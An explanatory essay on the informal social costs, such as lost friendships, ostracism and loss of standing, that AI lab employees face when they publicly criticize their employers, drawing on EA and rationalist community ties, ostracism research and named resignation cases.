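# Social and community costs for AI employees who criticize their employers

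## The communities around the AI labs and the kinds of social cost

Employees of AI companies who publicly criticize their employers can face social costs. Friends may drop them, colleagues may stop trusting their judgement, funders may pass them over, and strangers may attack them online. These costs are separate from what the company can do through the job or the contract, such as dismissal or the loss of shares. The companies discussed here are the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A critic here is a current or former lab employee who publicly faults the employer. A recent example is Jacob Coxon, whose post announcing his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

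Employees who complain can have an unpleasant time in any industry, but AI is unusual because many of the people who first worried about its dangers knew one another before the labs grew large. Some of them founded or joined labs, while others stayed outside to study or fund safety work. People in both groups continued to share houses, forums and charities.

### Where the staff came from

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes it as a social and ideological movement as well as a philanthropic one. Members often find friends, flatmates and partners through EA. The movement took shape between about 2007 and 2011, partly among donors in New York and partly around philosophers in Oxford, and at first it focused on global poverty. Over the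 following decade, many members came to think that advanced AI might be among the gravest dangers facing humanity, and some changed careers as a result.

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which came out of the effective altruism (EA) group in Oxford in 2011, has for years encouraged people to work on AI risk, and its job board has carried vacancies at the labs. The reasoning is roughly that someone will fill a safety post at a lab in any case, and that a person who takes the danger seriously will do more good in it than one who does not. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview with a founder of EA institutions who now works at Anthropic, includes a segment on the case for working there, followed by others on whether the company is doing enough and whether anyone can trust it. Some people within EA have long objected to this kind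 of advice because it supplies talent to a race they would rather slow down. The advice also affects how criticism is received, because a lab employee who took the job for moral reasons probably has friends who did the same, and they may take a public statement that the lab is behaving badly as a judgment on their own choice.

The rationalist community grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, first on a blog in 2006 and from 2009 on the forum LessWrong. Its declared subject was how to reason well, but AI was a central interest from the start, because in 2000 Yudkowsky had helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute first aimed to hasten the creation of machines smarter than people, and turned to their dangers only some years later. It settled in Berkeley, where readers moved to be near it and each other, and many of them lived in group houses.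 The community's route into the labs was less organised than EA's. People read the arguments and concluded that AI would be the most important technology of their lives, and some decided to build it themselves, carefully. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky, who wants AI development halted, with getting many people interested in human-level AI and helping DeepMind find funding.

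The Bay Area technology scene is much larger than either. Its engineers, founders and investors move from company to company, recommend one another for jobs and invest in one another's startups. Altman ran the startup incubator Y Combinator before turning to OpenAI full time, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman came from the payments company Stripe. For an engineer in this scene, a lab may simply be the best next job, with high pay, hard problems and former colleagues. The scene has no common doctrine about AI risk, but its members depend on referrals and on a reputation for being good to work with, and an engineer who publicly criticizes an employer puts both at risk.

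Part of this scene turned against people who worry about AI's dangers. Accelerationism, or e/acc, is the view that AI should be developed as fast as possible, and the name of the online movement that holds it. The movement appeared on Twitter in 2022. Its name plays on "effective altruism" (EA), and its loudest advocates were pseudonymous. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a wider audience in a manifesto that listed existential risk among the ideas he opposed. A month later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. The board said he had not been candid, but two of the four directors who voted him out had ties to EA, and accelerationists took the episode as proof that "doomers" would wreck a company if given the chance. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI may kill or disempower humanity. An employee who raises safety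 concerns can therefore be attacked by strangers who see the criticism as another move by an enemy camp.

### How closely the circles overlap

The best-documented ties involve one family. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, whose brother Dario is its chief executive. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The company had not announced the hire, but a spokesperson confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman (2025). When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, before Anthropic was founded, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers who advised it, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was by then engaged to Daniela.

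The same few people were housemates, future in-laws, adviser and advised, and funder and recipient of a grant. None of these ties is improper in itself, and the parties disclosed them. Social scientists have long noted that overlapping ties, meaning several relations with the same person at once, work differently from single ones.

Transformer adds several more cases from Anthropic. Amanda Askell, an early employee, was formerly married to William MacAskill, one of EA's originators. Ben Mann, a co-founder, published a blog post in 2019 on why he now identified as an effective altruist. Askell, Dario Amodei and the co-founder Jack Clark have all signed a public pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The article says dozens or even hundreds of other employees have "almost certainly" signed it too, but this is a guess. The Amodeis have since distanced themselves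 from the movement. Transformer is part of the same pattern, since it discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

Perhaps the most useful testimony comes from Karnofsky, who wrote on LessWrong in early 2026 about who could review Anthropic's safety claims from outside. He noted that "a lot of our employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community", meaning the people inside and outside the labs who work on preventing harm from advanced AI. He was describing a problem for his own employer's plan, since the same employees might become donors to the reviewers, so he probably had little reason to invent it. His choice of forum also seems to illustrate this integration. On a forum such as LessWrong, a critic's accusation, the lab's defence and the comments of mutual friends can all appear on one page, along with readers' votes.

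Overlap between work, friendship and housing can make criticism more socially damaging for the critic. Someone whose colleagues, friends and landlord are different people can fall out with the colleagues and still have the others. When the same people fill all these roles, a quarrel about a model release can also strain the critic's friendships and home life. But overlap also makes it harder to punish a critic, because a housemate would have to find another tenant and a friend of ten years has more to weigh than one blog post. Knowing who is married to whom and who lives together doesn't show which effect is stronger. The documented ties concern founders and senior people, mostly at a single lab. They show that friendship and employment mix near the top of Anthropic, but they include no instance of anyone being punished for speaking.

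### Most employees probably belong to none of this

No lab appears to publish figures on how many of its staff belong to EA or the rationalist community, and membership is vague enough that it would be hard to survey. Conference registrations give a rough idea. In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, according to Transformer. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

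These numbers are tiny relative to the size of the companies. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. Its headcount in February 2026 was between those figures, so the registrants made up at most about 3% of the staff, and more likely about 1%. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. Registration for one event surely undercounts sympathizers, perhaps badly, but even if ten Anthropic employees shared the movement's outlook for each one who registered, they would still be a minority of the company.

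Growth on this scale also makes the typical colleague a recent hire. More than four in five of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had arrived since the end of 2024. In another *Scoop* (2026), an unnamed source told Axios that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees join for the right reasons. A single unnamed source is weak evidence of what he thinks. Axios cites several people for its report that the company's hiring interviews include a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. That is better evidence that the company does not assume its employees share a motive.

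A new engineer with a family in San Jose and friends from a previous job may therefore never face many of these social costs. Criticizing the lab could end that person's employment without affecting their social life. A smaller group is more exposed, made up of safety researchers, policy staff, early employees and others who socialize in the same circles they work in. They are also, quite plausibly, the people most likely to have safety criticisms. A few hundred people are a small part of a company of 5,300 but would be a large part of the AI safety field, so a critic who leaves a lab for a safety organisation may find friends of their old colleagues already there.

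### What counts as an informal sanction

An informal sanction is a loss that other people deliberately impose on someone because of that person's criticism. The critic must lose something they had or could fairly expect, such as companionship, trust, a chance at a grant, or freedom from harassment, and the loss must be one that would not have happened had they kept quiet. The definition excludes acts of the employer, because an employer that dismisses or sues a person uses powers that friends and strangers do not have.

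Several ordinary things look like social costs of criticism. A critic who calls a lab reckless has to expect people to disagree. Friends also drift apart after a job change, whether or not anyone has criticized anybody, because they no longer eat lunch in the same building. A critic may stop going to parties because the conversation has become tiring, and that loss may hurt, but it is the critic's own decision. If the critic stays away because he or she expects a cold reception, that is good evidence of fear, but it doesn't yet show that people have been cold.

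In a hypothetical case, Mara, an engineer, leaves a lab and writes that it released a model before finishing the safety tests. Her friend Tom, who still works there, posts a 2,000-word rebuttal, and the two still go climbing together as usual. Mara may be annoyed, but Tom has not sanctioned her, because she has lost nothing. He would have sanctioned her if he had told their friends that she was no longer worth listening to on any subject.

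Priya's case is harder to judge. She hosts a monthly dinner, mainly for people from the lab, and stops inviting Mara after the post. Mara has clearly lost something, and Priya clearly chose to exclude her, but the reason is unknown. Colleagues who left at the same time and said nothing would be a useful comparison. If they still get invitations, the post is the likely cause. If Priya invites only current staff, Mara has lost touch through the ordinary drift that follows leaving a job. Without such a comparison or an explanation from Priya, which people rarely give in these cases, the claim that the post was the reason is only an allegation, however sure Mara feels.

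Mara's former manager asks her old team to keep away from her. The loss, the choice and the reason are all clear, but this is not an informal sanction, because the manager speaks for the company to people whose pay and promotion depend on how they respond. Lena's case is harder to classify. She is on the team and shares a flat with Mara, and she now moves out, though the manager did not ask for that. If she left because of the post, her leaving is an informal sanction in addition to the employer's act. If she left because she feared for her job, it is closer to an effect of the manager's request. Overlapping ties are likely to produce such mixtures, and an outsider will often be unable to separate them.

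The kinds of social cost differ in which part is hard to prove. Critics who lose friends or are ostracized, meaning ignored or left out by people who used to include them, can usually identify the loss but not prove the reason for it. In online attacks, the reason is clearer because attackers quote the post that angered them, but the harm is difficult to measure. A rejected funding application is hard to link to the criticism because the funder may give no reason and most applications fail anyway. Loss of standing, which is how far peers trust a person's judgement and want to work with them, is the hardest to prove because people don't announce that they think less of someone. Peers may also have good reason to think less of a critic. If Mara's post was full of errors, colleagues who trust her less are judging her work. A loss counts as a penalty for speaking only if a careful critic would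 also have suffered it.

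## Lost friendships and exclusion from social life

Disapproval does more harm where ties overlap, partly because one quarrel can damage several relationships at once. A quarrel between Mara, the critic in the hypothetical case, and Lena, her teammate and flatmate, could affect them both at work and at home. News of a quarrel also travels faster where friends know one another. Eight friends who work at the same lab make 28 pairs, any of which can discuss Mara when she isn't there. Some of the eight will hear about her post from an annoyed colleague before they read it. Someone who hears the same complaint from three friends may count it as three opinions, although all three got it from one person. A correction spreads just as fast, which can help Mara, but only if somebody tells her what people are saying.

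A host who likes both Mara and her former colleagues then has to either invite everyone and risk an unpleasant evening or leave somebody out, and it is easier to leave out one person than eight. The host may exclude Mara even while thinking she was right. Balance theory in psychology describes a similar pressure, in which people find it uncomfortable to have two friends who dislike each other and often cool towards one of them. Where social circles barely overlap, few people face this choice, because most have met only one side.

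An invented example shows how much the overlap between friends and colleagues could matter. Nadia and Felix each have ten close friends, including one colleague for Nadia and eight for Felix. Both publish the same criticism of the same lab. Suppose that each colleague has a one-in-four chance of ending the friendship and that the other friends don't mind. Nadia will probably lose no friends, and at most one. Felix will lose two on average. If his colleagues decide independently, the chance that all eight stay is 0.75^8, or about 10%, so he has about a 90% chance of losing at least one.

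Felix's colleagues talk to each other, though, so they probably won't decide independently. In the extreme case, they all follow one person's lead. Felix still loses two friends on average, but he now has a 75% chance of losing nobody and a 25% chance of losing all eight at once. The tighter the group, the more likely it is that they all stay or all leave. Someone deciding whether to speak may think much more about the chance of losing everyone than about the average loss.

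The example assumes that a colleague is equally likely to end a friendship with either critic, though Felix's friendships may be stronger because of the overlap. For Felix to expect no greater loss than Nadia, the chance of each colleague ending the friendship would have to be about 3% instead of 25%.

No one knows how many people at the labs live like Felix. One person who visited the Bay Area for AI safety work, for no more than about six weeks at a time, wrote in a forum comment that at nearly every social event there, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the visitor's own office. The visitor had not found this in Boston, Oxford or Washington. Someone who comes to a city for work will meet a lot of colleagues, so the comment probably overstates how much residents socialize with people from their own office.

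### What research on ostracism found

Psychologists have studied ostracism in thousands of people with a computer game called Cyberball. A participant passes a virtual ball with two or more other players, believing they are real people, although the program controls them. In one version, everyone gets an equal share of the throws. In the other, the participant receives the ball twice at the start and then never again, without explanation. Afterwards, the participant answers questions about mood, self-esteem or belonging, or does a task that measures, for example, aggression or willingness to help.

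Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues (2015), in *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, combined 120 of these studies, with 11,869 participants, all randomly assigned to one of the two versions. On the first measure after the game, excluded players did worse than included ones by 1.36 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. If scores follow a bell curve, the average excluded player did worse than about 91% of included players. On the last measure, taken a little under five minutes after the game on average, the gap was 0.73 standard deviations. By the same calculation, the average excluded player then did worse than about 77% of included players. Some of the drop is probably recovery, but some may be because the first and last measures in a study were often about different things.

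The size of the effect varied a lot across studies, and smaller studies tended to find bigger effects. This can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Hartgerink and colleagues doubted this explanation because even a small study can easily detect an effect of this size. Even if the average is somewhat too high, the effect could still be large.

The feeling of exclusion can outlast the experiment. In one experiment reported in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, excluded players still described a worse effect on them several hours after leaving the laboratory, even though the experimenters had already told them that the exclusion was staged.

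Being ignored by strangers in a ball game is very different from losing friends. The player has no history with the strangers and loses nothing by never seeing them again. A critic who loses a friend may also lose a lift to the airport, a reader for drafts and half of a shared social life. But the critic usually has some idea of the reason, may have expected the loss, and can ring somebody else that evening. The meta-analysis also counted only games in which every other player excluded the participant, so the 1.36 figure does not describe critics who lose some friends and keep others, as most presumably would.

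The other big difference is how long the exclusion lasts. Kipling Williams, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, has proposed that exclusion lasting months or years leads to helplessness, alienation and depression. Hartgerink and colleagues note that nobody could test this in a laboratory, because ostracizing volunteers for a year would be impractical and unethical. Cyberball experiments do show that people mind exclusion even when almost nothing depends on it. That makes it easier to believe that an employee at an AI lab would dread losing real friends, but it doesn't show how often critics lose them.

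*Is Negative Attention Better Than No Attention?* (2014), by Jane O'Reilly and colleagues, compared ostracism with harassment in three field studies of people in ordinary jobs. The first found that employees considered ostracism more socially acceptable than harassment, less harmful, and less likely to be against their organization's rules. The second, a survey of people from various organizations, suggested that ostracism was in fact more harmful. Employees who reported more of it had a weaker sense of belonging, lower well-being and worse attitudes to their work, and these links were stronger than those for harassment. The third study repeated this result in one large organization and found that ostracism, but not harassment, predicted who had left three years later.

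Surveys of this kind can't prove that exclusion made people unhappy. Unhappy employees may notice more slights, or may withdraw first and then get fewer invitations. The finding about departures is a bit more convincing because the ostracism came first, although people who already felt out of place could have been both easier to overlook and more likely to leave. The evidence that losing a sense of belonging made people leave was also not statistically significant by the usual standard.

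The same research is a reason for caution about individual complaints. The University of Ottawa's *Workplace ostracism can lead to employee turnover and health problems* (2014) includes small things in its examples of ostracism, such as an ignored morning greeting or a missing invitation to an informal gathering. The Cambridge Blog reports that 73% of the employees in a sample studied by O'Reilly and colleagues had experienced at least one incident in the previous six months, and that people sometimes ostracize a colleague by accident, because they are busy or thoughtless. So a critic who notices a few snubs in the months after a post is experiencing what most employees experience without criticizing anybody. The snubs would suggest that the criticism caused them only if they were more frequent than before, or more frequent than other people's.

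The first of the three studies may matter most for a critic who still works at a lab. A company that bans retaliation can discipline a manager who shouts at an employee over a critical post. It is much harder to write a rule against colleagues who stop asking that employee to lunch, and they may not think they are doing anything wrong.

### What is known about former lab employees

Resignations make the news because of the employee's warning, the contract or the money involved, while the employee's friendships usually stay private. The best-known cases therefore contain only indirect evidence about lost friendships, which does not establish that anyone lost a friend by speaking out.

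Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later. He refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, at a potential cost of about $2 million in shares, according to TIME. He then campaigned with former colleagues. The NZ Herald lists former OpenAI employees William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Ziegler among the members of his group. In 2024, the group published an open letter calling for protection for employees who warn the public. One current and one former Google DeepMind employee also signed it.

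Some former colleagues were evidently willing to sign publicly alongside these critics, but the co-signers weren't necessarily close friends, and their support isn't evidence about the colleagues who didn't sign. Some current OpenAI employees endorsed the letter anonymously because, according to Kokotajlo, they feared retaliation from the company. Fearing an employer is different from fearing how friends will react, though anonymity gives some protection against both.

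Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced in May 2024 that she had left OpenAI, and she made her own concerns about the company public. In the same announcement, she wrote warmly of her teammates and manager. Her announcement is good evidence that a person can criticize a lab without first falling out with the people in it, but she wrote it before they had time to react. Saunders later testified before a US Senate subcommittee, and Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024, has criticized the company in the press. Outsiders can't tell from either fact who still socializes with them.

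Two more researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026, Tech Brew (2026) reported. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in the *New York Times*. She objected to a business decision, so safety researchers who stayed at OpenAI may have had less reason to take it personally than if she had called their work harmful. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a two-page letter in which he wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to study poetry and become "invisible". He announced this withdrawal himself as something he wanted, so it does not by itself show that his friends had excluded him.

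Colleagues who stay at a lab sometimes openly support its critics, and those who agree with the criticism have little reason to end a friendship over it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly replied that Coxon was correct.

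Critics who lose some of their friends may not say so publicly, because a complaint would embarrass the friends they kept and might end any chance of winning back the others. Critics who keep all their friends have no particular reason to mention it, so silence doesn't show whether a critic lost friends. A survey could distinguish the two cases by asking people who left the same lab in the same year, some with public criticism and some quietly, how many former colleagues they still see. If the critics had lost many more friends than those who left quietly, the most likely explanation would be that they spoke out, although people who were already unhappy with their colleagues may also be more inclined to criticize.

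### What people in Berkeley were afraid to say

There is better evidence about the fear of social exclusion. In February 2023 a visitor to Berkeley asked people in the local effective altruism (EA) and AI safety circles which opinions they found hard to voice. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked casually with about 30. Most had some involvement in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The published accounts, which use invented names, draw on around ten people.

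In several accounts, people withheld or softened criticism of AI labs. One person suspected that a friend's work at a lab might, at worst, help end civilization, but kept quiet, partly out of uncertainty and partly because saying so might damage the friendship. Another had doubts about Google supplying computing power to Anthropic, but did not raise them with friends who worked there because they might start to wonder whether he was on their side. He also thought he might apply for a job at the company. A former alignment researcher toned down his opinion of his old employer whenever anyone asked, because the field was small and he might need its goodwill.

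Another interviewee, whose friends and colleagues mostly belonged to EA, wanted to ask whether the movement was doing harm. He feared that if the answer led him to leave, his friends would stay in touch only superficially, and he had started looking for friends elsewhere. A commenter in a separate forum discussion later recommended that people who take jobs at AI labs do much the same, worrying that someone who depends on a lab for companionship may stay there after deciding that staying is wrong.

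People who stop being invited to parties can lose useful advice as well as company, even if nobody intends to harm their careers. In one account, a newcomer met an established professional by chance and was invited to an after-hours office party of a kind he hadn't known existed. Several prominent alignment researchers were there, and their ideas seemed likely to help his research.

The visitor acknowledges that these interviews are informal. The visitor included some stories because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising. The visitor also filled gaps with guesses and asked the interviewees to correct them, which some did more thoroughly than others. Few of the people described had worked at a lab, and the accounts concerning the labs are about what might happen. None of them describes a friendship that ended after someone spoke. Some of the fears had faded by publication,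 some months later. The person with doubts about the Google deal had become less worried about speaking to friends, though not about speaking to acquaintances. But the one who suspected a friend's work of being dangerous now held to that account more firmly.

The fear of losing friends may be exaggerated, but someone who keeps quiet because of it can't find out whether a friend at a lab would have minded the criticism. The silence also leaves the friend with the impression that nobody objects.

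### When activists refuse the friendship

The activist Holly Elmore believes this fear is widespread. In June 2025 she wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a forum thread, that she saw it in people's eyes when they considered opposing AI companies, along with a "fear of losing face within the inner circle". She was trying to recruit those people for her cause, and disappointment may have influenced her impression of them.

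Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. She spent years in effective altruist and rationalist circles. Her case shows that disagreement about the frontier labs can divide friends, and that sometimes the person who objects to the labs is the one who excludes others. It can't show what happens to employees who criticize a frontier lab, because she has never worked at one.

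Her protests against the labs strained some of her closest relationships in AI safety, according to the notes to her Doom Debates interview, *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me* (2025). The host, Liron Shapira, who belongs to PauseAI US himself, interviewed her again the following year in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, where she described the "betrayal" that made her leave those communities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superhuman AI. She was shocked that readers of LessWrong, Yudkowsky's old forum, seemed more excited by criticisms of the book than by the book itself, and she concluded that saving the world had never been their main interest. By this account, she left because her friends and allies had disappointed her, not because they pushed her out.

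Elmore has also refused friendships herself. In a farewell post to effective altruists, she wrote that she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab and would avoid social events where she would have to be nice to them. She said they could still contact her to reveal wrongdoing or get help leaving. One reader, who had given $30,000 to PauseAI partly because of her earlier posts, objected that she was writing off people like them. Another thought she might be right and agreed that so few people openly opposed working at the labs mainly because they feared the social consequences.

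Elmore's rule penalizes people for where they work, regardless of what they say about it. If an employee criticizes a lab but stays there, colleagues may resent the criticism, and activists who agree with it may still refuse to be friends with someone who works there. Resigning would remove the activists' objection but might make colleagues more resentful.

Others have lost Elmore's goodwill by joining a lab. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced that he was going to Anthropic. He explained at length that he thought companies like Anthropic were building something with a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore publicly called him a "sellout" and dismissed his explanation as "grade A cope", meaning that he was making excuses to himself. The journalist Mordechai Rorvig, whom she quotes in *Read “The moral critic of the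 AI industry”*, had at first felt that Carlsmith deserved some understanding. After seeing her post he wondered whether he had been too forgiving, and he was glad to be prompted to reconsider. Rorvig had no part in the quarrel, so his reaction is a small example of how one person's open disapproval can change how a bystander judges someone.

Not everyone in EA supports this kind of disapproval. *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic*, a forum post, describes a guest at a Bay Area party teasing a friend about working for a large AI organization. The author, who overheard this, took it as a mostly harmless joke but worried about where it might lead. The post argues that outsiders seldom know why someone took a job, that people respond badly to unsolicited advice, and that nobody yet knows which approach to AI safety will work. It accepts criticism of an organization's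 strategy but opposes judging or ostracizing the individuals who work there. After many readers objected, the author explained that the plea covered people doing safety work at the labs, not those who make the models more capable.

After the correction, at least one reader restored their vote but still disagreed. Several commenters pointed out that the arguments would protect a person in any harmful job, such as cigarette advertising. One of them compared the labs with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor before it collapsed in fraud. The commenter argued that it could have been very valuable if more people had confronted FTX's employees with their suspicions and judged the answers. The commenter also thought that a well-meaning lab employee would want to know that friends consider the work dangerous, and that this was worth an awkward conversation. The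 author had been through such a conversation at another party, where somebody berated them for saying "I work on AI" before learning that their work had nothing to do with advanced models.

The two sides disagree less about how to talk to lab employees than about whether those employees should lose standing in the community. The post's author accepts telling a safety researcher at a lab that the approach won't work, or suggesting a job elsewhere. The sternest commenter also thought it important to be decent and not to pressure people by implying that everyone agrees. But this commenter did not want people who work on making AI more capable to remain members of EA in good standing unless they had a very good reason or contributed a great deal in some other way. The commenter would still trade with them and occasionally ask for their ideas, but would not give them the trust that usually comes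 with membership.

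## Loss of standing among peers

A critic can lose standing with a friend without losing the friendship. In the hypothetical case, Tom may still climb with Mara every week but have decided, after her post about the safety tests, that she exaggerates. When somebody asks him who should review a draft, he suggests someone else. Mara never hears about the conversation, so she can lose a good deal of standing before she notices that fewer people write to her.

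Standing matters in these circles because much of the work depends on informal requests. Researchers find co-authors among people they already know, show one another drafts before publishing, and fill small workshops by invitation. A good reputation also helps an argument get read, since readers with little time will probably choose authors who have been right before. On LessWrong, votes from users with a lot of karma, the forum's points, count for more than votes from newcomers, so a few respected people can move a post up the page.

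Critics risk their standing when they say more than their evidence supports. A former employee who writes that a lab lied, when the evidence shows only that it changed its plans, gives people reason to doubt the rest of the account. Lab employees are more open to the charge of overclaiming than outsiders because confidentiality agreements may stop them from publishing the documents that would prove them right. If they publish anyway, or repeat what a colleague told them in private, people may complain that they can't keep a confidence. Even colleagues who believe the criticism may become more careful about what they say around the critic.

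Criticism can also hurt the critic's teammates. A safety team needs managers to listen to it, and if one researcher embarrasses those managers in public, they may become warier of the whole team. The teammates then lose influence because of a post they didn't write, and may resent the post even if they agree with it.

A post's effect on standing also depends on the audience. It may lower Mara's standing with her old team and raise it with safety researchers outside the lab, while most engineers at the company may never learn about it.

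### Whether it matters which lab the critic blames

Some people believe that criticizing Anthropic draws some social penalty in EA and rationalist circles, where criticism of OpenAI wins approval. A longtime organizer in the rationalist community made a version of this claim in a forum comment about EA's largest funder. The organizer wrote that the funder no longer minded criticism of OpenAI because their relations had broken down after the attempt to remove Altman. Criticizing Anthropic was still slightly risky, the organizer said, especially for anyone who said outright that the company should stop.

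Friendship is a simple reason to expect such a difference. One EA writer noted that people in the movement seem to find it acceptable to criticize global poverty charities, and that when GiveWell began evaluating them, its staff weren't friends with the people running them. Few prominent EAs could say the same about Anthropic. A forum commenter who had kept spreadsheets calculated that the company employed more than half of EA's safety researchers, weighted by talent. Another commenter doubted this, and any weighting by talent is a matter of opinion. But even if the share were much smaller, a critic of Anthropic would often be writing about readers' friends.

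Criticism of Anthropic has nevertheless done well on EA's own forum. In March 2025, burner2 (2025), in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, accused the company of playing down its ties to the movement to protect its reputation. The post seems to have reached a score of 314, which is high for that forum. In a comment that readers also upvoted, an Anthropic employee agreed that the company should be less evasive about those ties. The employee also observed that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from people associated with EA.

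As its name suggests, burner2 was a throwaway account, with no history and so no standing to lose. Its owner may have feared the consequences of signing the post. The votes show that readers welcomed the criticism, but not how they would have treated a colleague who made it openly.

An outside writer used his own name for a much harsher post on LessWrong in November 2025. He argued that Anthropic's leaders had gone back on assurances that they would not advance AI capabilities, had quietly weakened their safety commitments and had lobbied against regulation. One reader called the post among the most persuasive and important on the forum, and people congratulated the writer in person. An Anthropic employee, tired of such threads, replied that several of the people quoted had lied about the company before. Another reply, about a passage on a California bill, called one claim complicated and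 two others false.

The reply most critical of the writer himself came from a commenter with about two-thirds of their net worth in OpenAI shares and no obvious reason to protect Anthropic. They said the writer had a pattern of aggressive, low-quality critiques, and advised readers to treat the new post as a collection of links and mostly ignore the interpretation. They also wondered whether the writer's Russian background had led him to assume bad faith, a suggestion the writer resented.

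The pattern consisted of two of the writer's earlier posts, one about the head of the organization that runs LessWrong and one about a biology startup. The commenter disclosed being friends with the people criticized in both. So the writer seems to have lost the commenter's trust before he published anything about Anthropic, partly by criticizing the commenter's friends.

Jacob Coxon had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he made accusations against both when he resigned. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Stanciuc reported that Hubinger, in his reply agreeing with Coxon, also said Anthropic had no plan yet. Their replies show that a critic of Anthropic can keep the public respect of at least some colleagues, though two people are very few in a company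 of more than 5,000.

People may also go easier on Anthropic because they think it behaves better. Alek Westover, who writes about AI safety on a personal website, has said it was a mistake to be so critical of Anthropic in the past. Westover had objected that Dario Amodei puts the chance of AI causing something like human extinction at around 25% and is trying to build superintelligence anyway. Westover still thinks this is bad, but now credits Amodei for being open about the belief. Westover reasons that punishing people for honest beliefs that conflict with their actions may push them towards more comfortable beliefs. Westover also considers the safety culture at Anthropic and Google DeepMind better than OpenAI's.

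This retraction doesn't mention pressure from friends or peers, and the reasons given are enough to explain it. If many people reason as Westover does, they will criticize Anthropic less than OpenAI even if nobody would punish them for it. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare how peers treated named employees who made similar accusations, with similar evidence, against one lab or the other. Nobody seems to have done this. The known cases suggest that a critic of Anthropic should expect a detailed rebuttal from people whom readers know and like, but they give little support to the stronger claim that such critics generally lose their peers' trust.

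### The "public stance" debate

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, who posts as Ishual, urged the AI safety community to praise people who join a lab and speak out, and to be deeply skeptical of the motives of those who join and stay quiet. They argued that people who join labs to make AI safer but privately think the race between the labs is unacceptably dangerous should say publicly that they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. These employees should also press their employers to let staff say so without retaliation, and tell the public if an employer refuses.

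The argument depends on what people know about each other's opinions. Many employees might support an agreement to stop, but none can tell how many others would. A politician who never hears a lab researcher ask for a halt may conclude that the researchers are content. Bagiński and Buteau also thought what an employee loses by speaking helps show sincerity, since a person who only wanted a pleasant, well-paid job would avoid that loss. They still recommended keeping it small. An employee could say, for example, that they will help their lab win as long as there is a race, and that they want the outside world to stop all the labs at once.

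Buteau illustrated the difficulty with an anonymized conversation based on many with friends. The friend won't publicly endorse an international agreement because of "how much face I'd lose with my colleagues". Buteau replies that asking for the same limit on every company is more loyal than nagging one's own employer to hold back alone. The friend accepts the logic but still expects colleagues to react badly, and wonders about being fired. Because this is one side's reconstruction, it is decent evidence that some employees expect to lose standing, but it can't show how their colleagues would react.

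Several lab employees answered in the comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI repeated his often-stated public view that it seems really bad to race towards superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it from killing everyone, and said he wished people could coordinate not to. Another commenter opposed both a ban and a pause but supported Gao's decision to speak, and thought OpenAI and other labs should have a culture in which employees feel free to do so. An employee who works on making Anthropic's models more capable called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless. This person regularly said such things inside the company and had not found it particularly harmful socially, but did not expect the same at other labs.

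Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declined the request. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and he did not believe that making AI safe was so hard that every current plan was doomed. He expected that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy people at the lab and reduce his influence there. He worried that senior figures might come to see safety researchers as a group as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them. He was not worried about anyone being fired for it, since that would risk creating a martyr. When another commenter asked how likely leaders were to turn against safety researchers in this way, Nanda replied that it had surely happened to some extent already. He meant that leaders would prefer employees to keep quiet, and he did not expect significant retaliation.

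Nanda's reply describes in unusual detail how a lab employee might lose standing and who else would be harmed. He was describing what he expected at his own lab, where he knows the people involved. But he was also explaining why he had chosen not to speak, which may have made him more likely to notice the drawbacks of speaking.

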